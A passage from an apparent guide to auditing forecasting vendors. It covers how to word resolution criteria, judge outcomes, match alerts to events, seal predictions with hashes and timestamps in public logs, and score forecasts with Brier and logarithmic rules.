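The main objection to rewriting is that it tests the auditor's claim instead of the vendor's. If the vendor had large protests in mind and the auditor counts deaths, a poor score may only show that the auditor chose the wrong definition. Forecasters have told researchers that strict criteria stop them from saying what they mean. For instance, a list of specific concessions may leave out part of what it means for a government to "back down".

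The best way to avoid a dispute over the wording is to let the vendor review it first. Stastny and Lehner sent each question and its resolution criteria, with the original passage, to the government organisation that had produced the report. Reviewers there could edit the wording, and most of their edits concerned the definitions of vague terms. An auditor can do the same with a vendor if both sides agree on the text before the forecast period begins. If the vendor replaces a threshold of ten deaths with a march of 10,000 people, the auditor can still score the forecast, because the new claim can also turn out to be false. The vendor might choose a threshold that almost anything would meet, but that would also raise the base rate, which the auditor will later compare with the forecasts.

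If a vendor refuses to discuss wording, the auditor can choose two or three reasonable interpretations in advance, score the alerts under each and publish all the results. If the vendor does well under every interpretation, the choice between them hardly matters. If the results vary widely, how accurate the alerts were for a subscriber depended on how that subscriber read them. The vendor can still object that it meant something else, but its customers had only the wording of the alerts to act on.

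### Predictions already made

Once everyone knows the outcome of an alert, it is too late to agree in advance on what the alert meant, and each side would argue for the reading that suits it. Researchers have instead tried having one group interpret the forecast and a different group decide what happened.

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) applied this method to 14 documents on the Middle East, Africa and terrorism. Nine came from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two from the US government. The researchers extracted 237 predicted events, keeping the original wording as far as possible. For each event, at least three readers wrote down the probability that the document implied, ignoring their own opinions. Other people, who saw neither the documents nor those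 probabilities, then researched whether each event had occurred.

The three people who read every document agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70. When two outcome judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. From this figure the researchers estimated how often a single judge was right. If each judge is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

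a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79, which gives a ≈ 0.88

So about one verdict in eight was probably wrong. The true share may be higher, because judges who rely on the same news reports tend to make the same mistakes.

People can disagree about both the probability a vague forecast implies and whether the predicted event happened. For example, a US government document stated that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 50% and 30%. The two people who judged the outcome disagreed about whether it had happened.

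Fifty of the 237 events had no usable verdict. For the remaining 187, the inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, which is quite good calibration. Readers who know the outcome might unconsciously shift their interpretation towards it, so the researchers also had people read three of the documents before the events, and calibration was about the same. The method therefore seems to give a fair picture of a whole set of forecasts, though it is unreliable for any single one.

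This method works less well on difficult texts. In Stastny and Lehner's study, at least two readers interpreted the same report for 83 questions, and on 22 of those questions their probabilities were at least 50 percentage points apart. The readers had also given their own forecasts just before reading each report. In *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019), a commentary on the study, the psychologist David Mandel calculated a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and those they attributed to the reports. He concluded that the study had largely measured the readers' opinions. Even neutral readers would produce some correlation, because both forecasts concern the same events, but an auditor can easily avoid the problem by not asking readers for their own forecasts first.

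Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts using probabilities that analysts in a Canadian government unit had recorded in internal drafts and removed from the finished reports, so readers did not have to guess at them. Two outside experts judged only the outcomes, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both of them coded. Of the 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis, 94% were on the right side of 50%. A vendor whose system produces probabilities internally but publishes only "high" or "elevated" could give an auditor the same kind of record.

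Even so, about 20% of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event clearly. About 16% of all the unconditional forecasts never received a number because words such as "could" and "might" were too imprecise. Leaving out such cases can make a forecaster look better than they are, so Mandel and Barnes included them with middling values. The average Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090 when they included the ambiguous outcomes and to 0.097 when they included the forecasts without numbers, but both are still good scores.

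The same researchers later worked from verbal probabilities in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017) and could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts, leaving out 44%. An auditor should always publish the share left out. Getting 90% of codable alerts right is much weaker evidence of a vendor's skill if half its alerts were too vague to code.

Forecasters who judge their own vague predictions can count loose matches as correct. In 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct. Twelve of the 127 were only "essentially" correct, meaning they had come true or would within a year or two of the date. One prediction was that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he defended it by pointing to the devices people carried in their pockets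 and on their belts.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the same set of predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. The volunteers judged them right about as often as wrong. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and only about a quarter of the verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Unlike the outcome judges in Lehner's study, the volunteers knew whose predictions they were judging, and some may have been too harsh. But the gap between Kurzweil's own figure of 86% and the volunteers' figure of roughly half is so large that a vendor's own grading of loosely worded predictions is worth little without a second opinion.

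One outside judge is not enough either. In *Better Together*, 15 people rated the reasoning in 64 analytical reports. Their individual ratings were unreliable even after training, but averages across several raters had good reliability, and the study recommends using at least three. Judging whether a riot happened is easier than judging reasoning, but three is still a sensible minimum for vague alerts.

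### Scoring a stream of alerts

Many vendors send warnings when their systems detect something, instead of answering a fixed list of questions. An auditor then has to match warnings to events before counting anything. IARPA's Open Source Indicators programme faced this problem when it paid research teams to forecast events such as protests and disease outbreaks from public data.

One of the systems, EMBERS, came from a team led by Naren Ramakrishnan at Virginia Tech. From November 2012 it issued forecasts of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, using tweets, news, blogs and economic data. Each alert gave a date, a place, the type of protest, the group likely to take part and a probability. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, compared the alerts with its own list of protests reported in newspapers, so the developers did not decide which events counted.

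MITRE could then measure false alarms, missed events and lead time, as well as how closely each matched alert described its event. Suppose that the invented vendor sends 200 alerts in a year with 120 episodes of serious unrest, and that 60 alerts each match a different episode:

- Precision, the share of alerts that an event followed, is 60 / 200 = 30%. The other 140 alerts are false alarms.
- Recall, the share of events that an alert preceded, is 60 / 120 = 50%. The vendor missed the other 60.

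Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. With unrest in 10% of country-months, constant alerts for every country would give perfect recall but only 10% precision. A vendor that sent a single alert, about a country already in revolt, could have perfect precision and miss almost everything. EMBERS had a component that suppressed weaker alerts, which let its operators accept more missed events in return for fewer false alarms. The right balance depends on the customer. Tetlock and Mellers point out that missing a major event usually brings more blame than a false alarm.

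The rule for matching alerts to events can affect a system's score more than the quality of its predictions does. Suppose the vendor sends an alert about Country A every week for ten weeks, and a riot breaks out in the tenth. Precision is 100% if every alert before the riot counts as a success, but 10% if each riot can match only one alert. The time window matters just as much. Assuming for simplicity that the risk of a riot is 10% a month everywhere, random alerts would achieve 10% precision with a one-month window and 27% with a three-month window. The vendor's 30% would be well above chance with the shorter window but only slightly above it with the longer one. The auditor should therefore fix the window and the matching rule before seeing the alerts.

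Lead time also needs a definition. The EMBERS evaluation measured it from the alert to the first news report of the event, because the aim was to predict events before they were reported. By that measure, an alert sent on the morning of a riot can get a day of lead time if newspapers report the riot the next morning. For a company that needs three days to move its staff, the auditor should count from the alert to the event itself and treat anything under three days as a miss.

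### AI agents that write and resolve questions

Writing good criteria and looking up outcomes take time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that a person needed 13 minutes on average to resolve one question carefully, even with AI assistance. At that rate, checking the invented vendor's 1,200 monthly predictions would take 260 hours a year.

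Bosse and colleagues at the vendor FutureSearch gave the whole job to AI agents with web access. The agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts and drafted 14,073 questions about late 2025. Other agents added resolution criteria, then rejected any question they did not rate "great" for both quality and clarity, and any whose answer another agent might be unable to find. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 remained. One was whether a NATO member's military would shoot down at least one Russian drone over NATO territory between 15 October and 31 December 2025.

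In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 joined them for the 131 questions they disagreed on. An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 questions by hand and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have had no answer because the required data did not exist. Bosse and colleagues put the accuracy at about 95%. With only 100 questions checked, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.6% to 9.8%.

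The questions were also fairly good. About 4% needed annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. Outside forecasters were somewhat stricter. Of the 149 questions they reviewed, they accepted three-quarters, found 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

If 5% of yes-or-no answers flipped at random, a vendor with a true hit rate of 90% would appear to have 86%. An auditor can tolerate that error rate when trying to expose a vendor whose true hit rate is 60%, but not when ranking two vendors whose rates differ by a couple of points.

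However, the agents tended to make errors when they had to use a database with a search form, or when the press would barely have covered the event. A US attack on Greenland would have been widely reported, so the agents could safely infer from the lack of reports that it had not happened. But when they found no reports that the US Treasury had sanctioned at least five more people or organisations linked to Venezuela, they wrongly concluded that it had not. Most of the invented vendor's predictions are that a country will have no serious unrest, and in a country with few reporters, a riot that kills ten people may get only a paragraph in a local newspaper. An agent that missed it would wrongly score the vendor's prediction as correct. The auditor should therefore have a person check a sample of the "no" answers, weighted towards the countries with the least press coverage.

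## Recording predictions before the outcome is known

A clearly worded forecast helps an auditor only if the vendor cannot change it after the event. Scientists use preregistration to prevent such changes in their own work. Before collecting any data, they write down what they expect and how they will judge the result, then file the dated document where they cannot alter it.

At its simplest, recording predictions in advance prevents a vendor from changing them later. If the invented vendor gave Country A a 15% chance of unrest in July and riots then killed 14 people, it could later show customers a list with the figure changed to 60%, but a dated copy of the original would reveal the change.

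A vendor can also keep the same prediction and change how success is measured. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how often people share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost 100% of the time, largely because few posts are shared that often. When the task was to predict the number of shares, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. Someone who tried both could publish only the first result.

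Even a small change to a threshold can change whether a prediction counts as correct. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of automatic prompt improvement, recorded 18 predictions before the data were collected. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. One important miss would have become a hit if the researchers had recalculated the threshold afterwards, but they kept the one they had fixed in advance.

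The hardest fault to spot is when a vendor leaves out its wrong predictions, because auditors can't look for predictions they don't know about. If the vendor registers that it will make 1,200 predictions this year and later publishes results for 1,050, an auditor knows to ask about the other 150.

### Does it work in science?

Many countries require researchers to register clinical trials and the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks of 2015 with their registered plans. In 58 of them (87%), the published outcomes differed from the plan without the explanation that reporting guidelines require. Researchers added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new, and across all the trials they did not report 45%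 of the planned secondary outcomes.

Goldacre and his colleagues did not judge whether each change was justified, so the 87% figure may include legitimate changes. But changes often make the results look better. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones.

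Registration therefore let outsiders catch researchers who switched outcomes, although it did not prevent the switching. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. Getting the record corrected was harder. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter.

Psychologists have tried a stricter version called a registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, a journal reviews the plan before any data exist and, if it accepts the plan, guarantees to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison of 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary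 papers. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. The share of positive results was 69% with preregistration and 68% without. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though, with a median of 216 people against 116. Three earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results with preregistration, but all three included registered reports.

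One likely reason is that many researchers do not follow their plans and few people check. *The Uptake of Preregistration* reports that, of 459 preregistered psychology studies, 52% left out planned hypotheses and 57% added new ones. In a separate set of 201 papers, only 18% of reviewers and editors mentioned the preregistration. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers in its sample (28%) followed their plan or disclosed every departure from it.

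In a registered report, unlike in ordinary preregistration, someone compares the paper with the plan, and the results are published even if they are disappointing. For an audit, a vendor's registration needs both safeguards, because without them it may only make the vendor look careful.

### Registering a predictive model

Hofman and colleagues adapted preregistration for predictive modeling with a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before training the model, stating what it will predict, which data it will use, how its success will be measured, and which simpler method it will be compared with. They complete the second part after training but before the final test, recording the finished model, any changes to the plan, and whether they have already looked at the test data.

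The researchers tried the form on six doctoral students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one plan instead of listing options. One decided during training that there was a better way to fill in missing answers, but used the original method because of the form. At the end, the researchers asked what each student would do if the model scored worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data, which would make the final score too high.

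The trial had only six students and no comparison group, so it shows how people use the form but not whether the form makes published results more accurate. It also shows that people can fill in such a form without understanding its purpose.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested a different safeguard. A researcher who uses a language model to analyse data can keep changing the instructions until the desired result appears. Under their protocol, the researcher registers the whole method and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody could have tuned the method to that model. They tried 11 set-ups on 20 models, using two tasks where the true answer was known. When a set-up gave a false result on one model, it did not give one on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

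The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The task was to say which of two days' food had fewer calories, and a result counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time when the true rate was about 50%. With 100 pairs of days, a model guessing at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time. A model that reached it once by luck would miss it the next time in 69% of cases, even without the protocol.

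Forecasting vendors can get the same protection more simply, because nobody can tune a system to events that have not happened. Hofman and colleagues expect their form to be most useful where fresh data are hard to obtain, but a vendor that forecasts unrest gets fresh data every month. The auditor's main task is therefore to make sure that each forecast was made before the events it predicts.

### Sealing a prediction

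The easiest way to record a prediction is to publish it. An annual review of the AI industry does this, and according to State of AI Report's *Predictions*, it never edits the wording afterwards and gives a reason for each verdict. However, the review grades its own predictions. It counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses, so its hit rate is 20% if partial hits are excluded and 70% if they are included.

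A vendor that sells its forecasts will not want to publish them in advance. It can instead seal them and keep the content secret until after the event. For the invented vendor's July list, the steps are:

1. The vendor writes the probabilities for all 100 countries in a file, together with the resolution criteria.
2. It adds a long random string of characters to the file.
3. It runs the file through a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, a file with one letter changed gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file.
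4. It sends the hash, but not the file, to a time-stamping authority. The authority adds the date and time and signs the result digitally, so that anyone can detect a forgery. The vendor publishes the hash and the timestamp on 30 June.
5. After July, on a date it has promised in advance, the vendor publishes the file, including the random string.
6. Anyone can now compute the file's hash. If it matches the one from June, the vendor has not changed the forecasts.

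The vendor has to keep the exact file. Krägeloh, Bartholomew and Medvedev (2026), in *Quantum-resistant timestamping for open science*, warn that making an edit, undoing it and saving can change the hash, even though the text looks the same.

The random string prevents others from guessing the sealed predictions. If the vendor sealed only the sentence "Serious unrest in Country A in July: yes", a rival could hash that sentence and the same sentence ending in "no", and see which hash matched the published one. A list of 100 yes-or-no answers has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to try, but a rival who could guess the answers for the 80 easiest countries would have only 2²⁰, or about a million, left. A computer can try those in seconds. Adding a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and letters a–f) multiplies the number of possibilities by 2¹²⁸, which makes it too large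 to search even if the rival can guess most of the answers.

A timestamp is as necessary as a hash, because a hash doesn't show when it was made. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the hash of a research plan and reports that the researchers froze the plan at 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026. Only their private repository records that time, so readers can check a copy of the plan against the hash but can't verify the date.

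*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies that the time-stamping authority receives only the hash of a forecast, so it cannot leak the forecast. Krägeloh and colleagues prefer to store the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, because anyone relying on a date in an ordinary research registry has to trust whoever runs it. For most audits, a well-known registry is probably good enough, since the vendor would have to hack or corrupt it to change a date.

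### What a hash does not prove

Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) prepared twelve files that each named a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election but all had the same hash. In November 2007 they published the hash and announced that they had used a PlayStation 3 to predict the winner, then explained the trick in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. After the election, they could have revealed the file that named the actual winner and thrown away the rest.

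The trick worked because they chose MD5, an old hash function for which people can construct different files with the same hash. An auditor can prevent it by requiring SHA-256 or another function without this weakness.

But a vendor can cheat even if the hash function is secure. It can seal "yes" in one file and "no" in another, get both timestamped, and later reveal only the one that was right. This also works for lists. Suppose 90 of the 100 countries are easy to call and ten are uncertain. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers for those ten, so a vendor that seals a list for each is certain to have one that gets all ten right. Krägeloh and colleagues put the cost of a blockchain timestamp at a fraction of a cent, so timestamping all 1,024 lists would cost less than about $10.

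The time-stamping authority cannot expose this. The standard requires it to leave the customer's identity out of the timestamp, so outsiders cannot count how many timestamps the vendor has bought.

### A log that nobody can edit

The remedy is to count only the predictions in one public log. The vendor names the log before its first forecast and promises to reveal every entry by a fixed date. Any entry the vendor doesn't reveal by then counts as wrong. Each entry has a number, and nobody can change or delete one. If the vendor seals 1,024 lists for July, everyone can see that there are 1,024 entries, and the vendor must reveal them all.

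*Sealed Predictions*, by a pseudonymous developer called George, describes a working example, his own web app. Users cannot delete a sealed claim, because otherwise they could make many similar claims and remove the wrong ones. The app publishes each claim automatically on its reveal date, but George acknowledges that he could decrypt claims earlier. Early decryption would matter for a forecast that could move a share price, so a vendor worried about this should keep the file and log only its hash.

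Outsiders also need a way to tell whether the log's operator has altered old entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes one for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. Someone who saved last month's root can request a short proof that the current log still contains all the old entries in the same order. For a log with 1,200 entries, the proof needs at most 12 hashes. The invented vendor could manage without this structure because it publishes only one list a month, and anyone can keep a copy of a year's twelve entries.

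Some forms of cheating remain possible. An operator could show one version of the log to customers and another to the auditor, a weakness that Laurie and colleagues acknowledge. Customers and the auditor would discover this if they compared roots, so the vendor should also post each root somewhere public that it does not control. The vendor could also keep a second log under another company's name, or go out of business before the reveal date. Nor does the log prove who or what made the forecasts, so a human analyst could have written every list.

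A digital signature on each entry would at least stop the vendor from denying that it made a bad forecast. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for logging signed statements from a single issuer. The design was meant for supply chains, but it could also be used for a vendor's signed forecasts, which also come from a single issuer.

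### Giving the forecasts to someone else

A vendor does not need cryptography if it gives its forecasts to an independent organisation before the deadline. Live tournaments such as ForecastBench work this way, and their organisers also look up the outcomes.

Public forecast hubs do the same for quantities that health officials need every week. The CDC has run flu forecasting contests since 2013. In 2020 a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, to which dozens of teams sent weekly forecasts of figures such as deaths in each US state. Every team used the same file format and gave a range of possible values with probabilities. The hub kept the files in a public repository that recorded every change, so anyone could see if a team had skipped a difficult week. Teams had to describe their methods but did not have to publish their code, so a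 vendor with a secret system could have taken part.

A hub or tournament removes most of the opportunities to cheat that a vendor has when it keeps its own log, because the vendor controls neither the questions nor the record. But the questions may have little to do with what the vendor sells. Success at forecasting flu admissions in Ohio is weak evidence that a system can forecast riots in Country A. The vendor might also enter a more expensive version of its system than customers get, or several versions.

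An organisation can also publish vendors' forecasts without running a contest. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and reasoning from the vendors Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts and Metaculus. The forecasts have different dates, so the vendors did not all have the same information. The page dates each result by when Metaculus recorded it, which may be some time after the event. An auditor should therefore check that each forecast came before the event itself.

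### Who needs which record?

A buyer may already have the record it needs. If the vendor emails its list of forecasts to subscribers on 30 June, each subscriber has a dated copy that the vendor cannot edit. Two or three subscribers can compare copies to check that they all received the same forecasts. A buyer who is still deciding whether to subscribe can ask for three months of lists as a trial and keep them.

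Journalists usually need evidence that readers can also check. A tournament score is the simplest to cite. A sealed log is also acceptable if the vendor named it in advance and has revealed every entry. Checking one hash takes a few minutes. A file of old forecasts that the vendor sends to a reporter proves very little, even if the dates look right.

A rival has reasons to doubt the vendor, its customers and any auditor it pays. The rival is most likely to accept a contest run by a neutral organisation, where both companies answer the same questions by the same deadline. If there is no such contest for forecasts of unrest, the two companies could agree on one set of questions, exchange hashes of their forecasts before the deadline and reveal the forecasts on the same day, so that neither sees the other's early.

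### A minimum registration form

The form below covers the invented vendor's forecasts from July 2027 to June 2028. The vendor files it with a public registry on 1 June 2027, before making its first forecast.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 90% of monthly predictions are correct |
| Events | Ten or more deaths in riots, or in clashes between protesters and security forces, in each of 100 listed countries; full resolution criteria attached |
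| Forecasts | One probability per country per month, 1,200 in total; 50% or more counts as "yes" |
| System | Exact version of each language model, settings, hash of the instructions, and a list of the types of source it reads |
| Human role | Analysts may correct country names but not probabilities |
| Sealing | One file a month, with a random string; SHA-256 hash and timestamp in the named log by 18:00 UTC on the last day of the previous month |
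| Alerts | The vendor logs each alert as it sends it, with a country, an end date and a probability |
| Outcomes | Two outside judges, who have not seen the forecasts, decide by the 21st of the following month; a third settles disagreements |
| Reveal | The complete file on the 22nd of the following month |
| Measures | Hit rate, to test the claim; Brier score, to test the probabilities |
| Comparison | Each country's share of months with serious unrest from 2022 to 2026 |
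| Missing forecasts | A late, missing or unrevealed forecast counts as wrong and gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible |
| Changes | The vendor may update the system if it logs the date and the new version; the events, measures and comparison stay fixed |
| Other records | The vendor has no other log for this product and lists every contest it has entered |
| End | 30 June 2028, with all results published by 31 July 2028, whatever they are |

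The entry about the system follows *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which recommends recording exact model versions because providers may change a model without changing its name. The template also calls for the full text of the instructions. A vendor that considers the instructions a trade secret can register a hash of them instead, which will at least show when they change.

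The penalty for missing forecasts is deliberately harsh, because the vendor could hide its worst month if the form left out unrevealed months. Suppose the vendor's Brier score is 0.07 over eleven months and it fails to reveal the twelfth. Its score for the year becomes (1,100 × 0.07 + 100 × 1) / 1,200, or about 0.15. It would get a better score, 0.09, by giving every country the 10% base rate. An honest vendor can guard against losing a file by leaving a copy with its lawyer.

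## Scoring rules and what a good score can prove

The invented vendor could register its claim of "90% accuracy", seal every forecast and still meet the target without knowing anything about unrest. About 10 of its 100 countries have serious unrest in a typical month, so if it answers "no" for every country every month, it will be right on about 1,080 of 1,200 forecasts, which is 90%.

A vendor that tries to find the unrest can easily have a lower hit rate than one that always says "no". Suppose it answers "yes" for 20 countries a month and finds eight of the ten episodes, when 20 countries picked at random would include about two on average. It has also raised 12 false alarms and missed two episodes, so its hit rate is 86%, but most customers would still prefer it.

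The hit rate is a poor measure here because it gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed riot and leaves out how confident the vendor was. Forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as "yes". An auditor who has the probabilities can use a scoring rule instead.

### Two scores for probabilities

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome. If the vendor gives Country A a 40% chance of unrest, the forecast scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if unrest occurs and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it does not.

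The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over all the forecasts. The same 40% forecast scores −ln 0.4 = 0.92 if unrest occurs and −ln 0.6 = 0.51 if it does not. Lower is better for both scores.

Both scores are proper, which means that they reward honesty. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line of algebra. Let q be the true probability of unrest and p the probability that the vendor reports. With probability q the vendor scores (1 − p)², and otherwise it scores p², so its expected score is:

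q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The vendor's report affects (p − q)², which is zero when the vendor reports q and positive otherwise. The other term, q(1 − q), depends only on how uncertain the event is. A vendor that believes the chance is 40% expects to score 0.24 if it reports 40%, and 0.40 if it reports either 0% or 80%.

Leaving out the squaring makes the rule improper. Suppose the score is just the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (lower is better). If a vendor believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). Whenever q is below 50%, the vendor does best by reporting zero. For example, a vendor that believes the probability of unrest is 40% would expect a score of 0.48 if it reported 40%, but 0.40 if it reported zero. An auditor who used this rule would be rewarding vendors for hiding risks.

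*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) distinguishes proper scoring rules from strictly proper ones, under which every dishonest report has a worse expected score. The hit rate with a 50% cut-off is proper but not strictly proper. A vendor that believes a country's probability is 40% gets the same hit rate whether it reports 40%, 2.5% or 0%, so it has no reason to lie but also no reason to find out which countries have a 40% probability.

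### Scoring the invented vendor

Suppose the vendor gives every country the base rate of 10%. In a typical month, 10 countries score 0.9² = 0.81 and the other 90 score 0.1² = 0.01, so the average is 0.09.

Now suppose it has a system that can tell higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones. The system gives 20 countries a 40% chance of unrest and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. These figures match the outcomes, with unrest in eight of the 20 and two of the 80. The average score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the first group and 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0244 in the second. Over all 100 countries, the Brier score is 0.2 × 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.0244 = 0.0675.

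The system's skill compared with the base rate is 1 − 0.0675 / 0.09 = 25%. Its hit rate at a 50% cut-off is still 90%, because every forecast is below 50% and counts as "no". An auditor who looked only at hit rates could not tell this system from one that always predicts "no".

A Brier score means little without a comparison. If unrest occurred in 1% of country-months, a vendor that always forecast 1% could truthfully advertise a score of 0.0099, but nobody can average better than 0.25 in the long run on tosses of a fair coin. A vendor can therefore improve its score just by adding peaceful countries to its list. The base rate is the simplest comparison, and a market price is often harder to beat.

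### Taking the score apart

An auditor can split the Brier score to find out why it is good or bad. The first step is to group the forecasts by the probability that the vendor stated and work out how often unrest occurred in each group. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

- Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its actual frequency, averaged over all the forecasts. In the example it is 0, because 40% and 2.5% were both right.
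- Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, averaged in the same way. Here it is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² = 0.0225.
- Base-rate uncertainty is the score that the base rate alone would get, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The total is 0 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.0675, as before. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) combine the last two terms into a "refinement" score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. Their *Proper Calibeating* shows that every proper scoring rule splits into calibration and refinement, with its own measure of distance in place of the squared gap.

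The split is most useful when a vendor exaggerates. Suppose the vendor identifies the same 20 countries but gives them 80% instead of 40%, and gives the other 80 countries 0%. Its discrimination is still 0.0225 because the groups are the same, but its calibration error is now 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.4)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.025)² = 0.0325, which raises its Brier score to 0.10. The vendor now scores worse than the 0.09 from saying 10% everywhere, even though it knows a good deal about where unrest is likely.

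A customer with the track record can repair such forecasts using Foster and Hart's method, which replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same probability. The customer would learn to read this vendor's "80%" as about 40%. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run this removes all the calibration error, whatever the forecasts and outcomes. The method can't fix poor discrimination. If a vendor says 10% for every country, the corrected forecasts still won't show in which countries the event is more likely.

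Each group needs enough forecasts for its frequency to be informative. If the vendor states a slightly different probability every time, each group contains one forecast and its frequency is either 0% or 100%, so any system would appear to discriminate perfectly. The auditor can avoid this by rounding the forecasts to a few levels before grouping them, though the three terms will then add up only approximately.

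### When the scores disagree

The Brier and logarithmic scores usually rank forecasters in the same order, but they can disagree even when two forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second system gives 40 countries a 25% chance of unrest and the other 60 no chance, and unrest occurs in 10 of the 40 and in none of the 60. This system is worse than the first at picking out dangerous countries but better at identifying safe ones.

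The table compares both systems with the base rate. Its last two columns are for a hypothetical company with one office in each country. Unrest costs the company $100,000 at an unprotected office and nothing at a protected one. The company buys a month's protection for an office whenever the forecast makes that worthwhile.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Company's monthly cost if protection is $20,000 | Company's monthly cost if protection is $5,000 |
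|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all 100 countries | 0.0900 | 0.325 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 40% for 20 countries, 2.5% for 80 | 0.0675 | 0.228 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 25% for 40 countries, 0% for 60 | 0.0750 | 0.225 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

The first system has the better Brier score, and the rival has the better logarithmic score. A company that pays $20,000 for protection should choose the first system, since it can afford to protect only the most dangerous places. If protection costs $5,000, the company should choose the rival, because following its forecasts never leaves an office exposed. Foster and Hart point out that for every decision of this kind, the loss to someone who acts on the forecasts is itself a proper scoring rule. An auditor working for one customer can therefore use that customer's costs as the score.

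The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If one of the rival's 60 "safe" countries had a riot, the rival's Brier score for the month would rise by about 0.01, while its logarithmic score would become infinite and stay infinite however well it did afterwards. That penalty may be reasonable for someone who relies on a list of safe countries, but in a general audit it gives too much weight to one event, which might even be an error in the outcome data. The Brier score is therefore the safer default. An auditor who prefers the logarithmic score should set a minimum forecast in advance, for example by counting any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%.

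### Prizes for first place

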